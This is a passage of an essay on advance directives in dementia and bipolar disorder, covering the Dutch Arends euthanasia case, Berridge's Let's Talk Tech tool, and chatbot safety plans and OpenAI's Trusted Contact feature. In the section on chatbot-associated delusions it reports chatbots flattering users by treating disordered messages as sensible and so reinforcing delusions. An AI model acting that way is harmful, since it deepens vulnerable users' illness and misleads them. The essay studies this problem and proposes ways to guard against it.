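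The author may also have been wrong about what dementia would be like. Walsh (2020), in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, calls dementia a transformative experience because it changes the standards a person judges it by, and argues that the new preferences are legitimate. Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, reply that a person who adapts to a wheelchair has taken stock and reconsidered, which someone with severe dementia can't do. They argue that she has lost sight of her old values without ever rejecting them. They add that some people dread losing their mind more than any suffering, so the prospect of happiness in front of children's television would not console them.

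That reply is convincing for late dementia but less convincing for the years before, when Nora may well be able to notice that she likes being looked after more than she expected.

### Whether the author is still there

All these arguments except one of Dresser's assume that the person who wrote the directive and the present person are the same individual. In the simplified version of Derek Parfit's theory of personal identity that Wijsbek and Nys discuss, a person survives only as long as strong enough psychological connections, such as memories, link the earlier and later stages. Severe dementia destroys nearly all of these connections. The woman in the nursing home would then be somebody new, and a stranger's directive could not bind her. Dresser also made this argument. Dworkin believed that identity survives dementia, but conceded that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions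 if it did not.

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock answered in 1990 that the directive could keep its authority even if the author had ceased to exist. If the later individual is still a person, nobody else may take over her affairs. But if she has lost the capacities that make someone a person, the author keeps "something like a property right" over her, much as people may decide what happens to their own corpse. The comparison is strained because a corpse can't feel fear or pleasure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that extending such a right to conscious beings needs further defense.

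Even so, the identity objection may apply to very few people. In mild or moderate dementia, enough memory and character usually remain for the person who wrote the directive and the present patient to count as the same person. Once too little remains, the patient may no longer be a person in the philosophers' sense, and anyone raising the objection must then also answer Buchanan and Brock's argument.

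Jeff McMahan proposed a milder version, in which the same individual survives but the directive's author and the present person have less reason to care about each other as the connections between them weaken. He nevertheless sided with the author. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that his position is inconsistent and that such weak ties should undermine the directive.

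*Ending One's Life in Advance* (Battin and Kious, 2021) gives a more practical reply to the identity objection. After dementia, a woman's property is still hers, her spouse is still her spouse, and her family still owes her care. It also made sense for her to save for her old age. This is the most useful reply for an AI agent, because if the present Nora were a new individual, it would be hard to explain why the agent may spend the earlier Nora's savings on the present one.

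### The Dutch case

In the Netherlands, ending someone's life at their request is a crime, but a 2002 law exempts doctors who meet six requirements, including that the request is voluntary and well considered and that the suffering is unbearable, with no prospect of improvement. The law also allows a written directive to replace the request once the patient can no longer express their will. American laws on medical aid in dying have no similar provision. *Four End-of-Life Options to Avoid Living with Advanced Dementia* (Pope, Wechkin and colleagues, 2026) explains that people with early dementia have the capacity to ask but not the required prognosis of six months or less to live, and that they have lost that capacity by the time they meet the requirement.

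Wijsbek and Nys describe a 74-year-old patient they call Mrs. Cornel, whose mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia. After her own diagnosis in 2012, Mrs. Cornel wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she was "still passably conscious" and could no longer live at home with her husband. In January 2015 she changed that sentence to ask for it "when I deem the time is right." She kept the statement that she definitely did not want to go into an institution.

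She may have made the change because a doctor told her about a medical association policy, since abandoned, that required patients to confirm the request just before the procedure. If so, she made her directive seem to depend on a judgment she would later be unable to make, because she was trying to satisfy the policy. She also signed a printed clause accepting that a doctor might act on her request even though she might have changed her mind if fully conscious.

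Mrs. Cornel entered a nursing home in March 2016. She had worked in schools all her life. She mistook the other residents for her pupils and could not understand why they had become so unruly. At night she walked the corridors, banging on doors and looking for her husband. About twenty times a day she told the staff that she wanted to die. But when the geriatrician, Marinou Arends, asked whether she should help her die, Mrs. Cornel looked bewildered and said that would be going too far. Arends asked three times, and Mrs. Cornel never said yes.

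Arends observed Mrs. Cornel for a month and consulted two independent doctors, the treatment team and the family, who all agreed that the directive applied and that Mrs. Cornel was suffering unbearably. Arends carried out the euthanasia in April. She did not tell Mrs. Cornel what was about to happen, and she hid a sedative in Mrs. Cornel's coffee to keep her from panicking. Mrs. Cornel half rose during the procedure, and her family held her down. Arends took the movement for a reflex, and an anesthetist later agreed.

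Five bodies ruled on the case over the next four years, according to Buijsen (2022) in *Mutatis Mutandis on Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*. They disagreed first about the directive's wording. Asscher and van de Vathorst (2019), in *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*, report that the regional review committee thought it could mean either that Mrs. Cornel wanted euthanasia when she entered a nursing home or that she wanted it at a moment of her own choosing before then. Given this doubt, the committee thought Arends should not have gone ahead. It also thought the movement might have been resistance and that Arends should have taken it seriously.

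The medical disciplinary court held that the act was too serious to rest on an interpretation of an ambiguous text, and that Arends should have tried to discuss it with her patient. It gave her a warning, the lightest measure available. The criminal court in The Hague considered the same sentences together with Mrs. Cornel's conversations with her doctors, husband and daughter, and found her meaning completely clear. It saw no point in seeking confirmation from someone who could not understand what euthanasia was, and acquitted Arends in 2019.

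In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court (2020) upheld the acquittal. It ruled that a directive must specifically request euthanasia in the event of advanced dementia, but that doctors may use other evidence of the patient's intentions to interpret the wording. The patient must also be suffering unbearably. Even then, her behavior or words can rule out euthanasia if they show that her condition is not the one she provided for. The Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020) adds that the disciplinary court was wrong to rule out such interpretation, although its decision against Arends still stood.

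Under the Supreme Court's reasoning, a patient who has lost capacity can't withdraw her directive by objecting, but her objection may be evidence that she is not in the situation she wrote about. An obvious example is a patient who asked for release from misery but turns out to be cheerful.

This approach requires deciding which of the patient's words count. Mrs. Cornel's doctors took her statements that she wanted to die as signs of suffering, but did not take her answers to Arends as a refusal. That looks like picking the convenient evidence. One defense is that a person can express misery without understanding what euthanasia is, but can't accept or refuse it without that understanding. This defense works only if the doctors would also have given no weight to a yes. The disciplinary court, however, suggested that a consistent wish to die could have supported the request even though Mrs.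 Cornel lacked capacity.

The case does not settle what to do about Margo because Mrs. Cornel, unlike Margo, was miserable. Wijsbek and Nys emphasize that her directive and her present welfare supported the same decision, and Dutch law requires both. By Jaworska's criteria, she may have kept some of her old values. She was ashamed when staff found that she had soiled a floor, and she still longed for her husband, from whom she had never wanted to live apart.

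A contented patient could not lawfully receive euthanasia in the Netherlands, though Asscher and van de Vathorst think doctors morally should follow the directive even then. Before the trial, 220 Dutch doctors had announced in newspaper advertisements that they would never perform euthanasia on someone unaware of it. Wijsbek and Nys distinguish killing from letting die. They argue that nobody has a right to be killed, so a doctor who declines a request for euthanasia does not violate the patient's autonomy, but a doctor who imposes a treatment she refused in advance does. On their view, Margo's refusal of treatment binds her doctors more firmly than a request for euthanasia would.

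Dutch doctors rarely act on these directives. *No (true) right to die* reports that in 2022 six patients with advanced dementia received euthanasia on the basis of one, compared with 282 patients with dementia who could still ask for it themselves. *Euthanasia in advanced dementia*, a study of 14 real cases, found that those involved tried to reconcile the patient's past wishes, present expressions and visible suffering, and that agreement among them was important. In *Seeking consensus on dilemmas related to euthanasia in dementia* (de Boer, Coers and colleagues, 2025), 30 specialists in medicine, ethics and law considered 11 statements over three rounds and reached consensus on only seven.

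*Advance Euthanasia Directives in the Spotlight* (Miller, Dresser and Kim, 2018) took the case as a sign that such directives do not always work as they should. Mrs. Cornel had done nearly everything one could ask of someone writing a directive. She knew the illness firsthand, discussed her wishes repeatedly, updated the text and appointed her husband and daughter to see that it was carried out. Two official bodies still disagreed with the courts about what one sentence in it meant.

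### How tightly to bind oneself

An author may have the right to bind the present person and still use it badly. Um's *Vices in Autonomous Paternalism* gives the example of Amita, who directs that her death be hastened if she develops even moderate Alzheimer's disease, although she knows that she may be quite happy at that stage. She does turn out to be happy, and occasionally tells her caregivers that she wants to live. Um assumes that the earlier Amita was entitled to decide and that the later one can't revoke the decision, but criticizes the attitude behind it.

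Um treats autonomy as a virtue that people can have too little or too much of. Someone with too little lets others run her life, while someone with too much may become a "self-dictator" who controls later stages of her own life without regard for what she will value then. If Amita regards life with moderate dementia as worthless, she may also be showing disdain for everyone who lives with it. As a partial remedy, Um recommends the Daoist idea of *wu-wei*, which involves accepting more of what happens in one's life.

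Since Um grants Amita's right to decide, the argument gives neither a doctor nor an AI agent any reason to disobey her. It is advice for people writing directives, and it helps with easy cases, though it doesn't settle exactly where sensible planning turns into dictatorship. If Nora tells her agent to refuse any large payment to a new acquaintance, she is protecting the money her later self will live on. But telling it never to buy the celebrity magazines she now despises would deny her later self a harmless pleasure for the sake of appearances, even though Nora won't be in her right mind by then.

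### A device that carries out the wish

Arends had to decide that the directive applied to a particular patient at a particular time. Battin and Kious describe a thought experiment that removes this step. They imagine an "advance directive implant," a hypothetical medical device that a person with early dementia could choose while still capable and that would end their life at a time set in advance. The person could have it removed at any time, for any reason and without a test. If they did not, it would end their life without anyone else having to act.

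Battin and Kious see this as one of the main attractions. Families and doctors find it very hard to judge when dementia has become advanced enough for a directive to apply, and a device would spare them that judgment. Their misgivings also couldn't override the patient's choice. Battin and Kious acknowledge that the proposal is uncomfortable, and they quote early readers who found it disgusting. They also admit that some people might die sooner than necessary, or face pressure from insurers to accept the device.

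But in the Dutch case the misgivings were useful. They led Arends to spend a month with her patient and to consult other people, and meeting the Supreme Court's conditions requires somebody to look at how the patient is doing. A device with a fixed date would treat Mrs. Cornel and Margo alike. Arends also had to explain her reasons for four years afterwards, and nobody could ask a device to do that.

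The right to have the device removed would make up for some of this. It would give the present person more control than Dworkin would, because she could cancel the arrangement without proving that she had capacity. But she could use the right only if she remembered that the device was there.

Battin and Kious also consider a version of the device that responds to the patient's condition or to instructions from authorized people. It could adjust to changes that a fixed device would miss, but it would also let others take control, which may be what the patient wanted to prevent. Nora's agent involves a milder form of this choice. Her monthly donation is like the fixed device because it goes out whether or not anyone thinks about it. An agent that could pause the donation when she seemed upset would be more responsive, but she would then depend on how it interpreted her moods and on whoever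 set it up.

### Visitors and spending

Suppose Nora writes now that only family may visit once she often fails to recognize people, because she doesn't want her choir friends to remember her that way. Her instruction to keep donating to the donkey sanctuary until her savings fall below $20,000 also stands. Three years later, she asks every afternoon where her choir friends are. One morning, when she still has $60,000 in savings, she sees the donation on a bank statement and tells the agent to stop it.

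The law tests capacity decision by decision, so if Nora can still decide whom to have tea with, the agent would invite the friends regardless of her old instruction. Dworkin instead tests whether she can direct her life as a whole. Once she no longer could, he would give her no right to decide about the tea, even if she understood the choice.

If Nora does lack the capacity to decide about visitors, Dworkin would have the agent keep the friends away, because how they remember her is a critical interest. He would accept that letting them in might be kinder, particularly if a refusal agitated her badly, but he would deny that it respected her autonomy. Dresser would let them in if Nora enjoys their company. Shiffrin would probably let them in too, simply because Nora is choosing to see them. Jaworska's answer would depend on why Nora keeps asking. If the friendships still matter to Nora and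 she feels ashamed of neglecting them, the agent should help by phoning the friends and reminding her who is coming. If she is only lonely, the agent could look for other company and leave the old instruction in place.

Dworkin would presumably keep the $40 donation going, since his own examples include a person who directs that their property go to charity instead of paying for their care. Dresser's view gives the agent little guidance while Nora has plenty of money, because stopping the donation would not affect her daily life. It would favor stopping once the donation competed with her care for money, perhaps well before her savings reached $20,000. Jaworska would probably not treat one irritated remark as a new value. It would be harder to dismiss Nora's objection if she said for weeks that the money ought to go to her daughter and seemed to think it wrong to send it elsewhere.

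If the present Nora were a different individual, neither instruction would bind her. Buchanan and Brock would give the author control only if the present Nora were no longer a person. She almost certainly still is one, since she misses her friends and can read a bank statement.

These disagreements matter less here than for Margo, because most mistakes can be corrected. The agent can hold back the $40, tell Nora's daughter why, and pay the sanctuary later if the objection passes. A visit can't be undone, but one awkward afternoon will do little to change how the choir remembers her. Keeping the friends away is harder to justify, because the agent would have to overrule Nora every day and would probably lie to her about where they were, much as Arends hid the sedative.

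Under the Dutch Supreme Court's approach, someone would also check whether Nora had this situation in mind. She was picturing embarrassed friends around a woman who didn't know them. If they come once and she sings along, her reason for the rule may no longer apply. The agent or her daughter could work that out only if Nora had written the reason down. Nora could also note now which instructions she would want kept even if she later begged to drop them.

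## Recording choices about monitoring and companion technology in early dementia

Nora's instructions so far assume that she wants an AI agent. Her daughter may want to add a camera in Nora's kitchen, a tracker on her phone and a robot that chats to her in the evenings, and Nora may not want any of them. Let's Talk Tech is a web tool that Clara Berridge, a professor of social work, developed with colleagues at the University of Washington. People with mild dementia use it to discuss such devices with a care partner, usually their spouse, and to record which ones they would accept. This is the closest anyone has come to testing an AI directive about the technology itself, whereas other researchers have built AI proxies for treatment choices.

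### How families decide without it

Relatives often choose these devices for safety, but the person they want to protect may care more about something else. Berridge (2024), in *Technologies for Caregiving and Aging in Place*, described an earlier study of older people and their adult children. Whenever a parent and child disagreed about location tracking, sensors or cameras, the child was in favor. All the children underestimated how well their parents could understand what the devices did. When families can't agree, relatives sometimes pressure the person, bypass them or hide the device.

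Officials are also unsure what to do. Berridge informally surveyed 42 investigators from Adult Protective Services in Washington State. Forty had seen, or believed there were, cameras in homes or care facilities. About three quarters did not know what to recommend when someone lacked the capacity to consent to monitoring.

No default setting would suit everyone. In an interview with Eckart (2023), in *Q&A*, Berridge recalled speaking on the same day with a woman who compared her daughter's sensors to the Gestapo and with someone who had no support network and wished someone cared enough to watch her on camera.

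### What the pair does

The tool's content comes from two earlier studies. In *Domain Experts on Dementia-Care Technologies*, Berridge, Demiris and Kaye (2021) asked specialists which devices would soon be common in dementia care, what risks they carried and how to reduce those risks. One specialist had found that older people who could pause a device rarely did so but felt calmer having the option. In *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology*, Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2022) asked 825 people about five such controls. Ninety-four percent considered the ability to pause a device very or extremely important, and people with memory problems wanted these controls about as much as everyone else.

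*Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2022) describes the tool, which the two people use together on a computer or tablet, without a professional. Its four modules cover location tracking outside the home, activity sensors inside it, web cameras, and companion robots that use AI to talk with the person. The text is in short, concrete sentences, and the program can read it aloud.

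Each module explains what the technology does, without naming any product, and lists its main benefits and risks. The person with dementia picks out those that matter most to them, and the two participants discuss how they feel about the technology. The person then records whether they would want it used, not used, or used only under certain conditions. They also say what they think of alternative kinds of support, so that refusing a camera doesn't seem like refusing help.

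After the modules, the program presents general questions about control, such as whether the person wants to know when a device is monitoring them. It then produces a report that summarizes the choices and the discussion, and the pair can reopen and edit the report later.

The tool leaves the two people to talk through any disagreements. Its introduction says they can share the choice, but the preferences it records are those of the person with dementia. Berridge and colleagues describe no procedure for pairs who still disagree after using it. Some pairs in the pilot study did reach agreement, including one that discussed what to do if the person with dementia could no longer safely stay home alone.

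This arrangement keeps the person from being outvoted, but they may still feel guilty with their care partner sitting next to them as they answer. Some participants worried about being a burden, and one said she didn't want her husband to "always have to do everything." That is a good reason to accept a camera, but if Nora said yes for her daughter's sake and her daughter later moved away, a bare "yes" would mislead whoever read it. The question about which benefits and risks matter most helps because it captures some of the reasoning behind the answer.

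### The pilot

Berridge and colleagues invited 110 people with mild Alzheimer's disease from two pools of research volunteers. Thirty-three enrolled with a care partner, and 29 pairs (88 percent) finished the study. All 29 completed all four modules, and only two needed a second session. The researchers thought families outside a study would probably skip the modules that didn't interest them. The participants were also unusual, in that all but one of the pairs were couples, nearly everyone was white, and each person received $150.

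About half the pairs found parts of the conversation uncomfortable, but all of them said it was worth it. Most people thought the tool was balanced, and the five who disagreed all thought it favored using the technology.

Participants answered questionnaires before and after using the tool. Care partners' accuracy about what the person with dementia wanted rose by 30.5 percent, according to Berridge's slides. *Pilot Study of a Self-Administered Advance Planning Tool for Technology Use* (Berridge, Turner and Liu, 2022) reports that care partners also felt better prepared to make decisions, and that both they and the people with dementia felt they understood the technologies better. The gains were generally smaller for the people with dementia, whose understanding improved for only two of the four technologies.

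Because there was no control group, the pilot can't show how much of this improvement the tool caused. The first questionnaire alone may have prompted couples to start talking. People who have just spent an hour on a researcher's program may also want to say it helped. They can also feel that they understand a sensor when they don't.

The rise in accuracy is more convincing, because feeling more confident wouldn't by itself make care partners' answers more accurate. But they had sat beside the person during the session, on average only four days before the second questionnaire, so some improvement was to be expected. The improvement doesn't show whether they would still know the answers two years later, when they might need them.

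Six of the 29 people with dementia didn't remember the tool well enough to rate how easy it was to use. Nora could therefore agree to a tracker on Monday and sincerely deny on Friday that she had agreed, while still having the capacity to decide about trackers. The report would prove that she had agreed, but she would be entitled to decide again.

Some participants in the pilot also felt they didn't need any of these devices yet and found it hard to say how they would feel once they did. People in 12 of the pairs wanted the tool to describe more situations from later in the illness. Berridge and colleagues agreed that these were needed but pointed out that Alzheimer's disease impairs abstract thinking, which makes it even harder than usual to imagine one's future self.

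Waiting until the devices are needed isn't a solution either. Two people with dementia struggled to understand the questions, and their care partners believed they had already reached the middle stage of the disease. One care partner thought her husband would have shown better judgment and more consideration for her earlier on. She may well have been right, although a care partner has a stake in which answers count as good judgment.

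### What people chose

Berridge's slides list the choices of 16 pairs. Eleven accepted location tracking, four were unsure and one refused. Only three accepted a companion robot, while five were unsure and eight refused. Five of the 16 refused every device inside the home. A relative who took someone's "yes" to location tracking as willingness to be monitored in general would often be wrong.

The 29 people with dementia in the pilot were much more united about control:

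| What the person wants | Yes | Unsure | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know if a technology is monitoring them (one answer missing) | 27 | 0 | 1 |
| To stop using a technology if they become uncomfortable with it | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| To be able to pause a technology for privacy | 25 | 4 | 0 |
| To be asked again in case their feelings change | 21 | 3 | 5 |

The answers about stopping matter to the dispute over earlier and present wishes because nearly all these authors let their later selves opt out. If Nora accepted a tracker but also gave this answer, her daughter would be following her recorded wishes by removing it when Nora complained. But the wording doesn't specify whether the answer still applies once Nora has lost the capacity to decide. She might want her complaints to count on an ordinary afternoon but not when she is heading out the door at night. Adding a question about this to the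 tool could settle it.

### Agreeing to a companion that keeps changing

Companion robots were the hardest of the four technologies to explain. After finishing the module, some pairs were still unsure what the robots could do. When Berridge and colleagues asked more than 800 people whether a robot that talks and listens would make them feel less lonely, only 3 percent answered "definitely yes," as Eckart reports, and a quarter "definitely no." The respondents' most common concern was privacy.

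The products have changed since the pilot. Dementia Researcher's *Free AI Companion Phones for UK Dementia Research* (2026) announced that the company Amical would lend screenless AI companion phones to researchers studying people with dementia. Someone who accepted a "companion robot" in 2022 may have pictured a gadget on a table. It is unclear whether they also agreed to an AI companion on the phone, or whether someone who refused the robot would have refused the phone too.

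Advance consent would probably last longer if it described what a device does with the person's information instead of how the device looks. Nora could agree to a companion that talks to her but refuse one that records her conversations or infers her mood from her face. Berridge and colleagues asked about both practices in a survey on companion robots. One respondent, who already worried about how companies use personal information, added that "dementia would affect my ability to monitor abuse of information." Someone who expects to lose that ability has good reason to set limits early and to have another person check whether the device still keeps to them after an update.

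### Getting the report to other people

Several pairs in the pilot wanted to show the report to the rest of the family. One care partner had three stepchildren and expected there could be trouble with them later, even though the family was close now. The team then added a way to share the choices electronically using FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records between computer systems (Berridge, 2024, *Let's Talk Tech*).

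*Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2025) examined who would want the reports. Fifteen people with mild cognitive impairment or early dementia completed the tool with a care partner. Ten of the care partners wanted to share the report with family members, and eight with clinicians. The researchers also showed a report to 32 clinicians at four clinics. Thirty said they would want such reports for their own patients, and 25 wanted them in the electronic health record.

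That is a high level of interest, but clinicians can agree that a document would be useful without acting on it. Even the dedicated nurses in the SUPPORT trial didn't change treatment. Family members are more important readers than clinicians because they are the ones who install cameras in people's kitchens, but a third of the care partners didn't want to share the report with family.

### Whether anyone follows it

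A randomized trial began in February 2025. Its registry entry, *The "Let's Talk Tech" Tool to Support Decision Making About Technology Use*, sets out a plan to assign 120 pairs either to use the tool or to receive usual care, which here means no intervention. The planned completion date was April 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Comparing the two groups should show whether the improvements in the pilot were more than the effect of answering the same questions twice. It won't show whether the tool works better than an hour's ordinary conversation, because the trial has no group assigned to have one.

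The trial also will not show whether families follow the recorded choices. According to Syfrah (2025), a website that reproduces the registration, at the start and again after two weeks care partners rate how likely they are to honor the person's preferences. In the last survey, at three months, both people rate how confident they are that those preferences will be honored. Most participants will still have mild dementia by then and will be able to object for themselves.

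Suppose Nora uses the tool this year and refuses a camera. Two years later she breaks her hip, and her daughter buys one. The camera isn't connected to the report, so it will start recording as soon as someone plugs it in. The report has no legal force, and it doesn't show whether Nora was refusing a camera permanently or only while she could manage without one. Her daughter may not even have a copy. The University of Washington still restricts the tool to people enrolled in its studies and deletes their data after six years, though many people live with dementia for longer than that.

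Engineers could fix part of this. Since systems can already share the choices in a standard format, a home system could check them before turning on a new camera and ask the daughter for a reason if she wanted to override a refusal. She could still buy a camera that didn't check, but a system that did would make her notice that she was going against her mother's wishes, which she can easily avoid when the report is in a drawer.

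No published study appears to have followed people who used the tool to find out whether their families honored their choices as the dementia progressed. The pairs in the pilot recorded their choices more than four years ago, and many of the people with dementia are probably much more impaired now. Researchers could learn a lot by visiting those 29 homes and comparing the devices in use with the choices in the reports.

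## Instructions to a chatbot written before a mental health crisis

Unlike Nora, people with bipolar disorder usually recover from the state they planned for. They have episodes of mania (days or weeks of high energy, little sleep and inflated confidence) and of depression, but between episodes most can make their own decisions about treatment. Many have been ill often enough to know roughly what they will say and do next time. Psychiatry therefore has long experience with instructions meant to apply even if the patient who wrote them later objects. Some psychiatrists now want patients to write such instructions for chatbots too, but chatbots generally follow the user's most recent request.

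### Agreeing in advance to be overruled

*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) describes the psychiatric version of a self-binding directive as advance consent to involuntary admission and treatment in a future crisis. People write one because delayed treatment has harmed them before. Early mania can feel wonderful, so the person turns down help, and by the time they are ill enough for a hospital to detain them, they may have emptied a bank account or quit a job.

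*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports that supporters have promoted these directives since the 1970s and that mental health laws in parts of Europe, North America and Australasia now provide for them. The main obstacle has been timing. A directive does the most good early in an episode, when the person who wrote it may still have capacity, but a doctor who acts then may be overruling someone who is able to decide. A doctor who waits until capacity has clearly gone may be too late to prevent harm. Some proposals would apply the directive whether or not the person has capacity. Others would use risk as the test, or treat capacity as a matter of degree.

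Gergel and colleagues surveyed patients' views. In late 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed their questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 people with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder completed it. When asked whether it was a good idea for a person to want their care plan respected "even if they no longer agree with it" during an episode, 77 percent said yes, 13 percent were neutral and 10 percent said no.

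The researchers then analyzed the reasons that 565 of these people gave. Among the supporters, 89 percent wrote that illness distorts their thinking, and only 13 percent mentioned practical benefits such as a lower risk of suicide. Most respondents seemed to assume that a directive would take effect only once the illness had impaired their ability to decide, which they described as a distinct shift. This is somewhat reassuring about when to apply a directive, because it suggests that many people experience a recognizable line between well and unwell. But they were describing severe episodes from memory, and the shift may be hard for anyone to recognize in the first week, even if it is obvious afterwards.

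The survey probably overstates the support. Fewer than 6 percent of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and those who did were mostly white, female and well educated. The question began with the statement that some people think the idea is a good one. It also didn't mention force, so respondents could have wanted their care plan respected without considering that they might be held down for an injection.

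### The objections

The most serious objection to self-binding directives is coercion. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one respondent wrote, and 40 percent of those who rejected the directives raised a concern of this kind. The United Nations committee on disability rights goes further and calls for an end to all involuntary treatment and capacity assessments, though it supports people's right to plan ahead. The usual reply is that a self-binding directive is the patient's own request. One supporter, who already authorizes staff to detain them, wrote that "it gives back the power to me." Supporters were also somewhat more likely than opponents to have been detained (36 percent against 25 percent). With only 65 opponents, the gap could be chance, but there is no sign here that people who have been detained turn against the idea.

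Others worried that a directive would take effect in the wrong state. One person enjoyed being manic, got a lot done, and considered depression far more destructive, but expected a psychiatrist to push for treating both. Someone in this position can write a directive that applies only during depression, but only if whoever helps draft it allows that. Another respondent described a "very controlling" family and was daunted by the thought of being committed to a plan forever.

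People also pointed out that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the document. This objection is easier to answer for mental health crises than for dementia, because the person recovers after each episode and can revise the document in light of it. An expiry date would deal with most of the remaining cases.

None of this shows that such directives work. The best trials concern a milder, nonbinding document, the joint crisis plan, which a patient negotiates with the clinical team while well. Henderson, Flood and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of joint crisis plans on use of compulsory treatment in psychiatry*, randomized 160 people in England. Over the next 15 months, 13 percent of those with a plan had a compulsory admission or compulsory treatment, compared with 27 percent of the others. Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues (2013) found little difference, 18 percent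 against 20 percent, in a larger trial of 569 people, *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment for people with psychosis*. Clinicians at some sites had made little real use of the plans, a similar problem to the one in the SUPPORT trial.

People who write a self-binding directive are asking for compulsory admission, so fewer such admissions would also be an odd measure of its success. Gergel and colleagues make this point about advance planning in general. A fairer test would be to ask people, once they have recovered, whether they are glad somebody followed their directive.

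### A safety plan for the chatbot

Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues came to the subject through press reports of people who became delusional while using chatbots. According to *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025), they examined 17 such cases. Some users believed they were on a messianic mission, some that the chatbot was a god or a conscious being, and some that it loved them. Several had begun with everyday tasks and gradually moved on to personal and philosophical questions.

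Chatbots make this worse by being agreeable. When a user writes something disordered, the software tends to respond as though it made sense, whereas a friend might ask what they meant. Because the conversation drifts gradually, no single message looks alarming enough to trigger a safeguard. A patient's instructions could help by giving the software a fixed description of the signs of trouble, written before the drift began.

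The 2025 preprint of *Delusions by design?* proposes four tools. Personalized instructions, written by the patient and ideally a clinician, would list the themes of past delusions and the early signs of relapse, and would permit the chatbot to "gently intervene" if these reappear. The instructions might include an "anchoring message" from the patient to themselves, which the chatbot would show in a moment of doubt. Reflective check-ins would presumably have the chatbot pause a conversation to ask how things are going. Digital advance statements would build the patient's relapse plan into the chatbot's behavior. Escalation safeguards would bring in outside help.

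The cases behind the proposal are thin evidence, since they come largely from journalists and nobody knows how common the problem is. *Chatbot psychosis* (Kumari and Otermans, 2026) notes that there are no population studies. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), a conference-length version of the work, concludes that chatbots seem to reinforce delusional beliefs but have not been shown to cause schizophrenia in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Patients who know they are prone to psychosis still have reason to plan before that question is settled.

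The tools are untested. The preprint called for urgent trials designed with patients, and a year later the tools were still described as proposals. The group's fuller version, *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*, published in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, still includes digital advance statements.

### Daniel's instructions

Daniel is a fictional piano tuner with bipolar disorder. Each of his three manic episodes began with several nights of less than four hours' sleep. Each time, he then decided that his medication was dulling his hearing, and finally that radio presenters were answering his thoughts. During the most recent episode, he borrowed £18,000 and bought eleven pianos. He now uses a chatbot that can also send messages and make purchases for him. In March, when he is well and rather embarrassed, he sits down with his nurse and writes instructions for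 the chatbot.

The instructions take effect if two of his signs appear within a week. The chatbot should then refuse to help him with loans, resignation letters, any purchase over £300 or decoding the radio. It should ask how much he has slept and show him this: "You wrote this in March, when you were well. You felt this clear-headed last time too. Ring Miriam before you buy anything." If he carries on, the chatbot should tell him that it is about to contact Miriam, his sister, and then send her a short note asking her to call. It should not contact his employer. The instructions lapse after a week of normal sleep and a conversation with his nurse, or after 30 days if nobody has renewed them.

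Daniel wants the chatbot to refuse him things, which goes well beyond gentle intervention. Even so, this is much less coercive than hospital treatment can be, because a chatbot can't lock a door or give an injection, and Daniel can still fill in a loan form by himself. Detaining a person who hasn't yet lost capacity is hard to justify, but if the chatbot refuses Daniel while he still has capacity, he only loses some help with paperwork. The note to Miriam, however, can't be unsent, which is a reason to give it a stricter trigger than the refusals.

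Suppose Daniel asks the chatbot at three one October morning for help with a loan to rent a warehouse. He has mentioned that he has been up most of every night since Monday, and he stopped taking his tablets on Tuesday because middle C sounded wrong. The chatbot declines and shows him his earlier message. Daniel answers that he wrote it when he was flat and overmedicated, that he has never been better, and that the chatbot should delete the instructions and continue with the form.

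Suppose instead that Daniel has a new baby. He is sleeping three hours a night, he has complained that the tablets make him groggy at feeding time, and he needs a loan for a bigger van. Both signs are present, but he is well. He could have guarded against this by recording why each sign worried him, or by requiring one sign that tiredness can't explain, but he didn't think of it because he had no baby in March.

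### One nominated person, removable at any time

OpenAI already offers something like the note to Miriam. In May 2026 it began rolling out Trusted Contact, a feature for adults described in its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). In the settings, the user nominates one other adult, who receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. If that person declines, the user can choose someone else.

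After that, nothing happens unless OpenAI's automated monitoring detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger. ChatGPT then tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact themselves. A small team of trained people reviews the case, and OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree the concern is serious, the contact gets a brief email, text message or app notification. The message says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice on how to do so. It includes no details or transcripts of the chat.

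The feature would cover only part of Daniel's problem. A suicidal depression might trigger it, but filling a warehouse with pianos wouldn't, and he can't add warning signs of his own. But the feature already exists, a person checks every notice before it goes out, and Miriam has agreed to be contacted, unlike many people named in paper directives.

The user can remove the contact at any time. This is the biggest difference from a self-binding directive, which is written for the moment when its author wants to cancel it. If Daniel becomes convinced that Miriam is working with the radio presenters, he can delete her in the settings, and the warning that ChatGPT may contact her could well prompt him to do so. OpenAI's announcement does not specify whether removing a contact would stop a notice already under review.

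Still, OpenAI's choice is defensible for a product that anybody can switch on without advice. Some users will nominate a partner who later becomes violent, and they need to be able to remove that partner immediately, without having to prove to OpenAI that they are sane. People may also be more willing to sign up if they can leave. But the choice gives less protection to users who know from experience that they will push help away.

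A delay would be a compromise. Daniel could choose, while well, that removing Miriam as his contact takes effect only after 72 hours, or at once if his nurse agrees. Three days would outlast an impulse but not a manic episode, which can go on for weeks, and a delay long enough to outlast an episode would trap a person whose contact is a violent partner. It seems reasonable to let people set the length of the delay in their own directives and to offer a second way to remove the contact, through somebody else.

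### Why the last message usually wins

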